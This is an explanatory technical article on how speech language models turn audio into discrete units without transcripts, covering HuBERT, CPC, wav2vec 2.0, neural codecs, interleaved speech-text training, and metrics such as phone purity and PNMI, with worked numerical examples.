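# Discrete speech units learned without labels, and how they affect the interpretation of speech language models

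## What are discrete speech units, and how does a language model use them?

A discrete speech unit is one of a fixed set of numbered categories for short stretches of audio. A neural network trained on recordings without transcripts assigns each stretch to a category, so a spoken sentence becomes a list of numbers (71, 12, 63 and so on). A language model can learn to predict the next number much as a text model predicts the next piece of a sentence. A speech token is any discrete symbol that stands for audio in a language model, and units are the speech tokens that come from training without labels. A speech language model is a language model that takes in or produces speech tokens.

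A language model can receive speech as tokens or as continuous features, which are an audio network's vectors passed to it directly. *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features* (2025) compares the two. Continuous features keep more acoustic detail, but tokens suit a language model better because it already works by choosing the next symbol from a finite list. Tokens also let the same model produce speech as well as receive it. *The WER Trap* (2026) likens using tokens to treating audio as a "foreign language".

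### From a waveform to a list of numbers

A microphone turns sound into a waveform, a long series of air-pressure measurements. Speech systems typically work with 16,000 of these samples per second. A single sample can't distinguish one speech sound from another, since even a short vowel spans about a thousand samples. Linguists divide speech into much larger units. A phone is a speech sound as somebody pronounced it, and a phoneme is a category of sounds that distinguishes words in a language. English speakers release the p of "pin" with a puff of air and the p of "spin" without one. Those are two phones, but they belong to the same English phoneme because no two English words differ only in that puff.

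An encoder and a codebook convert audio samples into units. The encoder is a neural network that divides the waveform into short frames of fixed length and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each. HuBERT is the most widely used encoder for speech language models, according to *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models* (Maimon, Hassid and colleagues, 2025). Its first layers process 25 milliseconds of audio at a time, moving forward 20 milliseconds with each step (*Phone-purity Guided Discrete Tokens for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, 2025). At 16,000 samples per second, the window is 400 samples and the step is 320. Later layers mix in information from the rest of the recording, so each frame's vector also depends on sound outside that frame.

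The encoder learns from recordings that have no labels for the words or sounds they contain. Its training is self-supervised, which means that the targets come from the recordings themselves. HuBERT, for example, learns to predict a category for each hidden frame from the audio around it.

The vectors that come out are continuous, and two frames almost never get exactly the same one. A clustering algorithm called k-means therefore looks for a fixed number K of reference vectors, placed so that most frames lie close to one of them. The list of reference vectors is the codebook. If the encoder gives frame i the vector $v_i$, and the codebook holds $c_1, \dots, c_K$, then the unit for that frame is

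$$z_i = \arg\min_{k} \lVert v_i - c_k \rVert ,$$

which is just the number of the nearest reference vector. Everything else about $v_i$ disappears at this point.

### Encoder, unit language model, decoder

*On Generative Spoken Language Modeling from Raw Audio* (Lakhotia, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the system that later speech language models build on. An encoder with its codebook turns speech into units, a language model learns which units tend to follow which, and a decoder turns units back into a waveform.

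They wanted to do this without text for several reasons. Children learn to speak years before they can read, which shows that a learner can acquire a language from sound. Most of the world's languages have no large body of written text, and some with millions of speakers, such as Swiss German and Igbo, lack even a widely used standard spelling, so technology built on text is unlikely to serve them. Writing also leaves out most of what intonation conveys, in English as much as in Igbo.

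For the encoder they tried HuBERT and two other self-supervised networks, each with codebooks of 50, 100 and 200 units. The language model was a standard transformer, the design behind text models, with 12 layers. They trained it on 6,000 hours of speech to minimise

$$-\sum_i \log p(z_i \mid z_1, \dots, z_{i-1}),$$

the usual next-token objective with units in the place of words. Inside such a model, every position in the sequence has a vector that each layer updates. The vector after a given layer is called a hidden state, and the model converts the last one into a probability for every possible next unit.

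A sound that lasts for several frames often gets the same unit several times in a row. Lakhotia and colleagues merged these repeats before training, so that 10 11 11 11 21 32 32 32 21 became 10 11 21 32 21. In early experiments, the model did better without the repeats. The merged sequence no longer records how long each sound lasted, so their decoder had to supply the timing. The decoder was a text-to-speech network that took units instead of letters, followed by a second network that produced the waveform. They trained the text-to-speech network on recordings of a single reader, so the output is in her voice no matter who speaks into the system.

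The output sounded like English, with recognisable words and locally acceptable grammar, but it rambled. A speech recogniser transcribed part of one sample as "to defend himself from this information pride". One test of the language model checked whether it gave a real word, such as "brick", a higher probability than an invented one, such as "blick". The best unit-based system failed 31% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A comparison model that learned from automatic transcripts failed 3% of the time. On a grammar test, the best unit-based system was wrong 43% of the time, not far from chance.

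Lakhotia and colleagues trained their system without text but needed text to evaluate it. They ran the generated speech through a speech recogniser and scored the transcripts to assess whether the speech was intelligible and whether it made sense. These scores agreed well with human listeners' judgements.

### How much the units leave out

One second of audio with 16,000 samples of 16 bits each takes 256,000 bits. HuBERT alone does not reduce this. The version that Lakhotia and colleagues used computes 768 numbers for each of 50 frames, or 38,400 numbers per second, more than twice the number of samples. The codebook does all the compression by replacing each frame's numbers with one of 500 units. Identifying a unit takes 9 bits ($\log_2 500 \approx 8.97$, rounded up), so 50 units take 450 bits, a reduction by a factor of about 570.

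Kharitonov, Copet and colleagues (2022), in *textless-lib*, calculate bits per second by multiplying the number of units per second by the base-2 logarithm of the codebook size, rounded up. Real sequences need fewer bits than this because merging removes some units, and an efficient code can give shorter labels to the units that occur far more often than the rest. With HuBERT, they measured 125.5 bits per second for a codebook of 50 units and 210.6 for a codebook of 200.

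They also converted the units back into speech and ran a speech recogniser on the result. It got 24.2% of the words wrong with 50 units and 7.9% with 200, compared with 2.2% on the original recordings. The decoder caused some of those errors. The recogniser still got most of the words right, although the units use less than a thousandth of the original bitrate, and that would be impossible if they divided up the audio at random.

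### A unit beside a text token

A text model also works on numbers. Its tokeniser splits a sentence into words and pieces of words and replaces each with an entry number, which is as arbitrary as a speech unit's. Looking up a text token's number gives a string of letters, such as "cat", whereas looking up unit 137 gives a reference vector, an unnamed point in a 768-dimensional space. The unit's number depends on how the clustering ran, and a second run from a different starting point could give much the same group of sounds the number 12.

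Units are also much smaller than text tokens. In the training data for Spirit LM, a speech language model from Meta, 111,000 hours of transcribed speech come to 7.0 billion units and 1.4 billion text tokens (Nguyen, Muller and colleagues, 2024, *Spirit LM*). That is about 17.5 units per second after merging, against 3.5 text tokens, or five units for every text token. A word covers a variable number of units, and the sequence has no equivalent of a space to mark where the word begins or ends.

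Labrak et al. (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training*, found that the units align strongly with phonemes and also capture other acoustic information. Many papers call them "semantic tokens", which is misleading. *Discrete Audio Tokens* (2025) keeps the term for consistency but acknowledges that, for speech, the units are more accurately described as phonetic and typically carry no semantic content. Nguyen and colleagues call them phonetic tokens for the same reason.

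### Speech-only models and interleaved models

Lakhotia and colleagues' speech-only model receives and predicts nothing but units. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) calls such systems "pure" language models of speech and distinguishes them from those that combine speech with a text language model.

Speech-only models have trouble with meaning, and there is far less speech than text to train on. Maimon and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Cuervo and Marxer that the semantic abilities of speech-only models improve much more slowly with scale than those of text models, and that training would need about three times as much data. Zeng, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Speech-Text Pre-training with Synthetic Interleaved Data*, compare a text collection of 15 trillion tokens with a large speech collection of 400,000 hours, which is only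 36 billion tokens at 25 per second.

An interleaved model avoids some of this by also using text. Developers usually start with a trained text model, add an entry to its vocabulary for each unit, and continue training on sequences that switch between text and speech mid-sentence. To build such a sequence, they need a recording, its transcript, and the start and end time of each word. Finding those times for known words is called forced alignment. They then replace some stretches of words with the units from the matching audio and leave the other words as text tokens. A special marker at every switch indicates which kind of token comes next.

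Nguyen and colleagues give an example based on "the cat sat on the mat". With the markers written out in words, the model receives:

> text marker · the · cat · speech marker · 3 · 7 · … · 200 · text marker · the · mat

The units from 3 to 200 represent someone saying "sat on". A reader can't tell this from the sequence alone and learns it from a footnote in the paper.

Spirit LM starts from Llama 2, a text model with 7 billion parameters, and uses 501 HuBERT-based units at 25 per second before merging. It is trained on text-only, speech-only and interleaved data in roughly equal parts. The program chooses new speech and text spans at each training step. The word timings come from automatic tools or from the datasets, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that some may be wrong.

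Maimon and colleagues built the SIMS (Speech Interleaved Model Scaling) models on newer text models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. They got word timings from Whisper, a speech recogniser, and drew the length of each spoken stretch at random, with an average of ten words, until 30% of the words were speech. Zeng and colleagues used the same proportions but made their interleaved data without recordings. They trained a separate model to turn written words directly into speech tokens, and used it to produce 600 billion tokens of interleaved data from plain text. Their tokeniser learned from transcribed speech, so its speech tokens are not units in the sense used here.

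Neither Spirit LM's basic recipe nor the training of the SIMS models includes a transcription task. Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) stress in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* that the timed transcripts are used only to build the sequences. A stretch of speech is followed by the next words of the sentence in text, not by its own transcript. Any connection the model learns between the units for "sat" and the written word must therefore come indirectly, from both appearing in the same contexts.

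There is decent evidence that interleaving speech and text helps. Nguyen and colleagues tested their models on short spoken stories, where the model should give the sensible ending a higher probability than a wrong one and guessing scores 50%. A version of Llama 2 that they trained further on speech alone scored 54.8%, and Spirit LM scored 61.0%. On an easier set of stories with a spoken beginning and a written ending, Spirit LM scored 88.6%, against 71.9% for a version trained on both speech and text without interleaving. That last comparison calls for some caution, because eleven of the thirteen scores reported for the version without interleaving are identical to those in the row for a differently trained model, which looks like a copying error. Maimon and colleagues also found a benefit, but it depended on the underlying text model. With a small Qwen2.5 model, interleaving beat speech-only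 training on tests of meaning after about 5,000 steps, but with the older and weaker OPT-125M, it did worse at all but the largest training budget.

### Symbols without a readable meaning

A researcher studying how a text model reaches an answer can read its tokens, so she can find the position that holds the name in a question, alter it, and see how the answer changes. This is harder with speech units, because the symbols entering the model have no readable meaning, and neither do the symbols leaving it when the model answers in speech. The input units also come from another neural network, which makes errors of its own. When Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) repeated a text experiment on Spirit LM with spoken prompts, in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, it was "no longer obvious" which tokens held the subject of the sentence. They had to use forced alignment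 to find it, so their result depends partly on a tool outside the model. The source of a mistake is also harder to identify. If a model gives the wrong capital for a spoken country, the language model may lack the fact, or the encoder may have produced units that fit a different country's name. Playing the units back as sound only partly helps, because one unit covers a few hundredths of a second and the decoder is a third trained network, which fills in whatever the units left out.

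## How are units learned from raw waveforms without labels?

A text tokeniser starts from letters and spaces, but a waveform has nothing comparable. *HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) addresses the problem that a recording contains many sounds, with no dictionary of them available in advance and no marked boundaries between them. The method creates rough labels by clustering, trains a network to predict those labels for stretches of audio hidden from it, and then clusters the trained network's vectors to get better labels.

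### HuBERT's first round of training

HuBERT's convolutional encoder has seven layers, each of which slides a set of short filters along the output of the layer below. The first layer keeps one position in five and the other six keep one in two, so the encoder produces one vector every $5 \times 2^6 = 320$ samples, or 20 milliseconds. A transformer, with 12 layers in the base version, then combines information across the whole recording.

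Between the encoder and the transformer, the training program picks 8% of the frames at random as starting points, and replaces each of them and the next nine frames with the same placeholder vector. The gaps can overlap. A frame is kept only if the program picked none of the ten starting points that would cover it, which has a probability of about $0.92^{10}$, or 43%, so more than half of the frames are replaced. A full gap lasts at least 200 milliseconds, longer than most individual speech sounds, so the network can't fill it by copying the neighbouring frame.

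The targets for the missing frames come from mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a much older technique. Here, MFCCs are 13 numbers that describe the broad shape of the frequency spectrum in a short window. Hsu and colleagues added the first and second derivatives of each number over time, which makes 39 numbers per frame. They then ran k-means with 100 clusters on recordings from a 960-hour collection of English audiobooks. A fixed formula computes the MFCCs, so no neural network has been trained yet. The clusters match phones poorly, and knowing a frame's cluster removes only about a quarter of the uncertainty about which phone it belongs to.

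The network now has to predict the cluster number of every masked frame. If $z_t$ is the cluster number of frame $t$, $M$ is the set of masked frames and $\tilde{X}$ is the recording with its gaps, training minimises

$$L_m = -\sum_{t \in M} \log p(z_t \mid \tilde{X}, t).$$

(The formula in the paper leaves out the minus sign.) A frame adds 0.69 to the loss if the network gives the correct cluster a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 if it gives it a probability of 0.01. To compute the probabilities, the network multiplies the transformer's output $o_t$ by a learned matrix $A$ and compares the result with a learned vector $e_c$ for each cluster:

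$$p(c \mid \tilde{X}, t) = \frac{\exp(\cos(A o_t, e_c)/\tau)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\cos(A o_t, e_{c'})/\tau)}.$$

Here cos is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. The constant $\tau$ is 0.1, and dividing by it magnifies small differences in similarity.

The loss counts only masked frames, which matters most when the targets are poor. Hsu and colleagues trained several versions that differed in which frames counted, trained each one further on ten hours of transcribed speech, and measured its word error rate in speech recognition. With the MFCC targets, the error rate was 17.9% when only masked frames counted, 29.6% when masked and visible frames counted equally, and 96.4% when only visible frames counted. The network can predict the target for a visible frame by imitating the MFCC clustering, which teaches it little about speech. To fill a gap, it has to recognise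 the sounds on either side and learn what tends to come between them. With much better targets from a later round, the same three error rates were 10.8%, 11.6% and 13.8%.

A network can end up with better categories than the ones it learned from. Hsu and colleagues argue that this is possible because the targets need to be consistent more than correct. For example, if one cluster always lumps together certain s and f sounds, the network can still predict that cluster from the surrounding speech, and to do so it has to represent that speech well.

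### A second round with the network's own vectors

After 250,000 training steps, Hsu and colleagues discarded the MFCC clusters. They ran k-means again, with 500 clusters, on the vectors from the sixth of the transformer's 12 layers. These vectors are so much larger than MFCCs that the full 960 hours would not fit in memory, so they used a random tenth of the data. The new cluster numbers became the targets for a second round of 400,000 steps.

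With 500 clusters in both cases, a cluster number from the sixth layer removed about 69% of the uncertainty about the phone, compared with 29% for one from MFCCs. For their larger models, Hsu and colleagues repeated the procedure with the ninth layer of the second-round network and 60,000 hours of audiobooks.

In the first-round network, the middle layers gave the best clusters and the last few gave much worse ones. Hsu and colleagues suspect that the last layers had learned to reproduce the poor MFCC targets. In the second-round network, which was trained on better targets, the clusters generally improved with depth.

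### From vectors to a unit string

The units given to a language model usually come from a separate round of clustering, not from the cluster numbers that HuBERT learns to predict. Developers freeze the trained network, choose a layer, and run k-means again on that layer's outputs with however many units they want. Lakhotia and colleagues ran this clustering on 100 hours of speech.

For example, suppose each frame's vector has two numbers instead of 768, and the codebook has two reference vectors, or centroids: $c_1 = (1, 1)$ and $c_2 = (5, 4)$. The distance from the third frame, $(4, 4)$, to $c_1$ is $\sqrt{(4-1)^2 + (4-1)^2} = 4.24$. We calculate the other distances the same way.

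| Frame | Vector | Distance to $c_1$ | Distance to $c_2$ | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1.00 | 4.47 | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 1.00 | 4.24 | 1 |
| 3 | (4, 4) | 4.24 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 4 | (3, 2) | 2.24 | 2.83 | 1 |

The unit string is 1 1 2 1, and merging repeats shortens it to 1 2 1. The last 1 stays because a 2 separates it from the others. The fourth frame is almost as close to $c_2$ as to $c_1$. If its vector were (3.5, 2.5), it would be nearer to $c_2$, and the string would be 1 1 2 2, which merges to 1 2. A slight change in one frame can therefore alter the length of the merged sequence as well as its contents.

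K-means finds the centroids by repeating two steps. It assigns every frame to its nearest centroid, then moves each centroid to the average of the frames assigned to it. In the example, $c_1$ would move to about (2, 1.67) and $c_2$ to (4, 4). The assignments would then stay the same, so the algorithm would stop. The result can depend on where the centroids start, and Hsu and colleagues used 20 random starts.

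### Picking the right sound out of a set

HuBERT learns by predicting a category. Contrastive learning, an older approach, trains a network to pick the true piece of audio from a set that also contains wrong ones. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) developed one such method, CPC, in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. They argued that a network trained to predict the exact waveform would waste capacity on detail, whereas recognising the correct continuation requires only information shared by the past and future.

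CPC's encoder computes a vector $z_t$ for every 10 milliseconds of audio, and a second network summarises everything up to time $t$ in a vector $c_t$. For the frame $k$ steps ahead, each candidate $z$ gets the score $f_k(z, c_t) = \exp(z^\top W_k c_t)$, where $W_k$ is a learned matrix. The loss is

$$-\log \frac{f_k(z_{t+k}, c_t)}{\sum_{z'} f_k(z', c_t)},$$

with the true frame and the wrong candidates all included in the sum below the line.

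Neighbouring frames are so alike that the network learns little from predicting only a short distance ahead. Van den Oord and colleagues tested this by training a simple classifier to identify 41 phones from the network's vectors. The classifier was right 28.5% of the time when the network had learned to predict two steps ahead, and 64.6% of the time when it had learned to predict twelve. Accuracy was also higher when the wrong candidates came from the same recording (65.2%) than when they came from other recordings by various speakers (57.3%). A likely explanation is that a different voice or room makes a wrong candidate easy to rule out, so the network can succeed without telling the sounds apart.

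CPC produces continuous vectors and has no codebook, so Lakhotia and colleagues ran k-means on the vectors to get units, as they did with HuBERT.

Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, combined the contrastive task with masking and with a codebook that the network learns during training. The program masks about 49% of the frames. For each masked frame, the transformer's output $c_t$ has to be closer to that frame's true quantised vector $q_t$ than to 100 wrong ones from other masked frames in the same recording:

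$$L_m = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(c_t, q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{q'} \exp(\cos(c_t, q')/\kappa)}, \qquad \kappa = 0.1.$$

The quantised vector comes from two codebooks of 320 entries each. The network takes one entry from each and joins them, which allows at most $320^2 = 102{,}400$ combinations. This choice is hard to learn because training makes small adjustments, which usually leave the chosen entry unchanged. Baevski and colleagues used the Gumbel softmax, which adds random noise to the entries' scores and picks the entry with the highest result, but computes the adjustments as if the network had used a smooth mixture of all the entries. An extra term in the loss encourages the network to use all entries equally often.

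In wav2vec 2.0, the codebook and encoder train together, so a wrong prediction changes both. K-means clustering starts after the network has finished training and can only divide up the vectors that the network produces. It can use any layer of the transformer, whereas the wav2vec 2.0 codebook quantises the output of the convolutional layers, where each vector covers only 25 milliseconds. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the convolutional layers have too little capacity to give good units.

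"Wav2vec 2.0 units" can therefore mean either entries in the model's built-in codebook or clusters of its internal features. Lakhotia and colleagues used clusters, running k-means on the 14th of the large model's 24 layers. With 100 of these units, their language model failed to score real words above invented ones 50.2% of the time, which is no better than guessing, compared with 31.3% for HuBERT units and 31.7% for CPC units. A shortage of recordings doesn't explain the gap, because the wav2vec 2.0 encoder had learned from 60,000 hours of audio and the HuBERT encoder from only 960. Lakhotia and colleagues still did not conclude that one encoder was better, because they had not searched systematically for the best layer or clustering method for each.

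### Codecs: tokens that allow the audio to be rebuilt

A neural audio codec is trained to reproduce recordings, which HuBERT, CPC and wav2vec 2.0 are not trained to do. Its encoder, quantiser (the step that replaces vectors with codebook entries) and decoder usually train together to make the output match the input. Many codecs also train against a second network that learns to distinguish real recordings from rebuilt ones.

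Codecs are also trained without transcripts, but they are trained to reproduce their input, so their tokens have to record details such as the speaker's voice, room echo and background noise. *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) accordingly divides speech tokens into acoustic tokens, from codecs, and "semantic" tokens, which include HuBERT's units. *Discrete Audio Tokens* describes this division as too simple, because some codecs also capture phonetic content, and phonetic tokens work well for generating speech.

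One entry from a codebook of ordinary size can't capture all this detail. Most codecs therefore use residual vector quantisation, which SoundStream introduced to neural codecs in 2021. The first codebook gives a rough match, the second codes the error that remains, the third codes the error after that, and so on. Starting from the encoder's vector, $r^{(1)} = z$, each stage $m$ computes

$$q^{(m)} = \arg\min_k \lVert r^{(m)} - c^{(m)}_k \rVert, \qquad r^{(m+1)} = r^{(m)} - c^{(m)}_{q^{(m)}}.$$

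The decoder receives the sum of the chosen entries, $\hat{z} = \sum_m c^{(m)}_{q^{(m)}}$.

For example, two codebooks with two entries each can encode $z = (3.4, 2.5)$ as two tokens. The first codebook holds $(0, 0)$ and $(4, 2)$. The second entry is nearer to $z$, at a distance of 0.78, so the first token is 2. Subtracting that entry from $z$ leaves an error of $(-0.6, 0.5)$. The second codebook holds $(-0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, -0.5)$. The first entry is nearer to the error, so the second token is 1. The decoder adds the two chosen entries to get $(3.5, 2.5)$, which is 0.1 from $z$, compared with 0.78 after the first stage.

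The second token represents a correction that can follow any entry in the first codebook. The same second token can therefore contribute to very different sounds, which matters when interpreting a model that uses codec tokens.

Residual quantisation uses few bits but many tokens. Eight codebooks of 1,024 entries use 80 bits per frame, and a single codebook with the same range would need $2^{80}$ entries. EnCodec, a widely used codec from Meta, can use eight such codebooks at 75 frames per second, which produces 600 tokens per second of speech. *Discrete Audio Tokens* found that a speech recogniser did about as well on speech rebuilt from those tokens as on the original recordings, with 2.8% of words wrong in both cases.

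### Putting phonetic content into the first codebook

SpeechTokenizer and Mimi combine the two kinds of training. Both are codecs with residual quantisation, but they add a loss that trains the first codebook's output to resemble the vectors or units of a self-supervised encoder such as HuBERT. The first codebook then encodes mostly phonetic information, and the later ones add the acoustic detail needed to rebuild the audio. This doesn't require transcripts, because the self-supervised encoder was also trained without them.

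*Discrete Audio Tokens* compared the different types by training the same 357-million-parameter language model on each one, using 56,000 hours of speech. The scores below come from the same kinds of word and grammar tests that Lakhotia and colleagues used, but they count correct answers instead of errors.

| Tokeniser | Frames per second | Codebooks | Tokens per second | Real words | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
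| HuBERT units | 25 | 1 | 25 | 70.5% | 60.9% |
| EnCodec | 75 | 8 | 600 | 51.3% | 51.1% |
| SpeechTokenizer | 50 | 8 | 400 | 56.9% | 51.1% |
| SpeechTokenizer, first codebook weighted | 50 | 8 | 400 | 63.5% | 52.8% |
| Mimi | 12.5 | 8 | 100 | 62.2% | 52.3% |
| Mimi, first codebook weighted | 12.5 | 8 | 100 | 67.6% | 60.2% |

With EnCodec's tokens, the language model learned almost nothing about words or grammar, although those tokens preserve speech well enough for a recogniser to transcribe it. In the weighted versions, the first codebook was weighted 100 times as heavily as the others in both training and testing. This weighting brought Mimi's results close to HuBERT's, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the later codebooks. Their tokens outnumber the phonetic ones by seven to one, and without weighting they dominate what the language model learns to predict. The comparison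 can't separate this effect from other differences between the tokenisers, such as their frame rates.

### What changes when developers choose different units

To extract units from an encoder, researchers choose a layer, the number of units and the recordings used for clustering. The encoder usually fixes the frame rate. Labrak et al. studied some of these choices by training 51 speech language models. They started from small text models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters and trained each for only 300 steps, or about 157 million tokens. To measure how well each model predicted the next unit in new recordings, they averaged $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the correct unit and a lower average is better.

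For the smallest model and WavLM, an encoder similar to HuBERT, the loss was 2.15 with 125 units, 2.05 with 500 and 4.21 with 5,000. These figures only weakly support Labrak et al.'s conclusion that codebooks of up to 1,000 units work best, because predicting the next unit is harder when there are more units to choose from. A model that guesses at random among $K$ units has a loss of $\ln K$, which is 4.83 for 125 units, 6.21 for 500 and 8.52 for 5,000. The trained models improved on random guessing by 2.68, 4.17 and 4.31, so on this measure the largest codebook did best, slightly ahead of the 500-unit one. Lakhotia and colleagues had already warned against comparing likelihoods across different sets of units. Predictable units aren't necessarily useful either, since a tokeniser that gave every frame the same number would allow perfect prediction.

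Tests on speech and words are more informative. Lakhotia et al. found that rebuilt speech became clearer with more HuBERT units, as a recogniser's phone error rate fell from 16.7% with 50 units to 13.2% with 100 and 11.1% with 200. The language model's error rate at telling real words from invented ones was lowest with 100 units, at 31.3%, compared with 32.9% with 50 and 36.5% with 200. They suggest that a larger codebook gives different units to pronunciations that make no difference to the word, so the language model has to learn that they are equivalent. This effect may depend on the size of the model. When Labrak et al. replaced their smallest model with one of 360 million parameters, the loss on 5,000 WavLM units fell from 4.21 to 2.93, whereas the loss on 500 units rose slightly. Each comparison is fair because both models used the same units, so larger models probably do perform better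 with large codebooks.

The type of recording used for clustering matters more than the amount. Labrak et al. ran k-means with 500 units on 2,000 hours from each of four collections and tested the resulting models on audiobooks. The loss was 2.62 when the clustering data also came from audiobooks, and between 2.74 and 3.07 for the other three collections. Hsu et al. found that units learned from 100 hours of clustering data were hardly more informative about phones than units learned from one hour.

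Less evidence supports the choice of layer. Labrak et al. always used the last layer. Lakhotia et al. used layer 6 of the second-round HuBERT and cited the original HuBERT paper as precedent, but in that paper Hsu et al. took layer 6 from the first-round network and layer 9 from the second. None of these experiments establishes which HuBERT layer gives a language model the best units.

Frame rate has been tested even less here, because Labrak et al. kept it at 50 per second. Ten seconds of speech gives 1,000 frames with CPC, 500 with the original HuBERT, 250 with the version of HuBERT in the table above and 125 with Mimi. Fewer frames make a shorter sequence, which is easier for a language model to handle, but each token covers more audio and may span parts of two sounds. These tokenisers differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of frame rate by comparing their scores.

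### Where "without labels" stops

Some tokenisers that look much like HuBERT's learn from transcripts. CosyVoice, a family of speech generators from Alibaba, uses supervised semantic speech tokens, or S3. *Discrete Audio Tokens* describes how these are learned by placing a quantiser between two halves of a speech recogniser. The first half processes the audio, the quantiser reduces each frame to a token, and the second half must predict the transcript from the tokens alone. Training uses errors in the predicted transcript to adjust how the first half and the quantiser divide up the audio. The tokens therefore tend to keep distinctions that help spell out the words, and training does little to preserve any others.

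S3 tokenisers use either an ordinary codebook or finite scalar quantisation, which needs no list of reference vectors. This method squeezes each number in a vector into the range from −1 to 1 and rounds it to one of a few levels. With the three levels −1, 0 and 1, a vector of nine numbers has $3^9 = 19{,}683$ possible values, each of which is a token. Finite scalar quantisation does not depend on supervision, and some codecs use it too.

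The training signal matters more for interpretation than the type of quantiser. If HuBERT's units correspond to phonemes, the network has learned that structure from the audio, whereas the same correspondence in S3 tokens may come from the transcripts used to train them.

Labels can also influence a system whose encoder was trained without them. Lakhotia and colleagues chose layer 14 of wav2vec 2.0 by training a phone classifier for every layer on ten hours of transcribed speech and taking the layer whose classifier made the fewest errors. LLM-Codec uses text in a different way. Its codebooks consist of token vectors from Llama 2 and stay fixed during training.

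### Which tokenisers speech language models use

CPC, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and SoundStream all appeared between 2018 and 2021, and newer tokenisers mostly recombine their methods. According to *Discrete Audio Tokens*, by mid-2025 some speech language models, such as Spirit LM, still used units from self-supervised encoders, while others used codecs with phonetic content in the first codebook. One such codec is Mimi, used by Moshi, a spoken dialogue model from the French laboratory Kyutai. Some systems predict phonetic tokens first and then acoustic ones. Tokens from speech recognisers, like those of Zeng and colleagues, were the latest to become popular. *Towards General Auditory Intelligence*, a survey from later in 2025, still lists k-means on HuBERT or wav2vec 2.0 alongside codecs as a source of tokens, particularly for research on speech without text.

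Interpretability research has continued to use the older design as well, as in the 2026 experiments on Spirit LM by Modica and colleagues.

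## Which speech sounds do the units stand for?

A unit's number is arbitrary, so the only way to find out what unit 71 stands for is to examine the audio it is assigned to. Researchers convert recordings that already have phone labels into units and count how often each unit coincides with each phone.

The phone labels come from people or from a program. In TIMIT, a collection of 6,300 sentences read by 630 American speakers, human transcribers marked where each phone begins and ends. Larger collections usually have only a text transcript, so researchers use forced alignment, in which a program marks the phones that a dictionary lists for each word, even if the speaker didn't pronounce them all. Even ideal units would not get a perfect score, because these labels can be wrong and because a phone boundary can fall in the middle of a 20-millisecond frame.

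### Reading the table in both directions

Suppose the recordings have 300 labelled frames and the codebook has three units.

| Unit | /s/ | /z/ | /t/ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 100 | 300 |

Each row shows how often a unit occurs on each phone. Unit A, for example, occurs on /s/ 80% of the time. Each column shows how often a phone is assigned each unit, and /z/ is assigned B two-thirds of the time and A the rest. A phone's most common unit can occur more often on a different phone. B is the most common unit for /z/, but it occurs most often on /s/.

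Hsu and colleagues summarise such a table with three numbers. In the formulas below, $p(i,j)$ is the share of all frames that have phone $i$ and unit $j$.

Phone purity is the share of frames that would be right if every unit stood for its most common phone:

$$\sum_j \max_i p(i,j) = \frac{80+60+100}{300} = 80\%.$$

Despite this seemingly respectable result, all 60 /z/ frames are wrong, because no unit has /z/ as its most common phone. Labeling every frame /s/ would already be right for 47% of them. Phone purity also tends to rise as the codebook grows, and Hsu and colleagues point out that it would reach 100% if every frame had its own unit.

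Cluster purity reads the columns instead. It is the share of frames that have the most common unit for their phone:

$$\sum_i \max_j p(i,j) = \frac{80+40+100}{300} = 73\%.$$

Cluster purity, the share of each phone's frames assigned to its most common unit, goes down when several units share a phone, even if each unit always stands for that phone. A codebook with a single unit would score 100%.

Phone-normalised mutual information (PNMI) is the share of the uncertainty about the phone that disappears once the unit is known. The uncertainty is the entropy $H$, measured in bits. Without the unit, it is

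$$H(\text{phone}) = -\sum_i p(i)\log_2 p(i) = 1.51 \text{ bits}.$$

The uncertainty about the phone falls to 0.72 bits for a frame with unit A, 0.97 for B and 0 for C, an average of 0.56. PNMI is therefore $1 - 0.56/1.51 = 0.63$. PNMI uses the whole table, not just the largest entries, but it does not show which phones remain confused. Mixing up /s/ and /z/, which differ mainly in whether the vocal folds vibrate, counts as much as mixing up /s/ and /t/.

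Sicherman and Adi (2023), in *Analysing Discrete Self Supervised Speech Representation for Spoken Language Modeling*, use a fourth number, the V-measure. It divides the information that units and phones share, $I$, by the average of their two entropies:

$$V = \frac{2I}{H(\text{phone}) + H(\text{unit})} = \frac{2 \times 0.94}{1.51 + 1.58} = 0.61.$$

A large codebook has high unit entropy, so the V-measure falls if the extra units add little information about the phone. But a single score can't show whether the codebook has too few units or too many.

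These differences matter when the number of units changes. Suppose C splits into two units, each with 50 of the /t/ frames. Someone reading the units could still identify the same phones, but two of the scores would fall.

| Measure | Three units | Unit C split in two |
|---|---|---|
| Phone purity | 80% | 80% |
| Cluster purity | 73% | 57% |
| PNMI | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| V-measure | 0.61 | 0.55 |

### What happens as the number of units grows

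Hsu and colleagues compared their clusters with phone labels from a speech recogniser's forced alignment. They ran k-means ten times for each setting and measured PNMI on audiobook recordings set aside for development. Going from 100 to 500 clusters raised PNMI from 0.575 to 0.686 for the sixth layer of the first-round HuBERT, but only from 0.253 to 0.287 for MFCCs. The extra MFCC clusters mostly divided up the same phones, so phone purity rose only from 33.5% to 35.6% while cluster purity fell from 9.9% to 3.1%.

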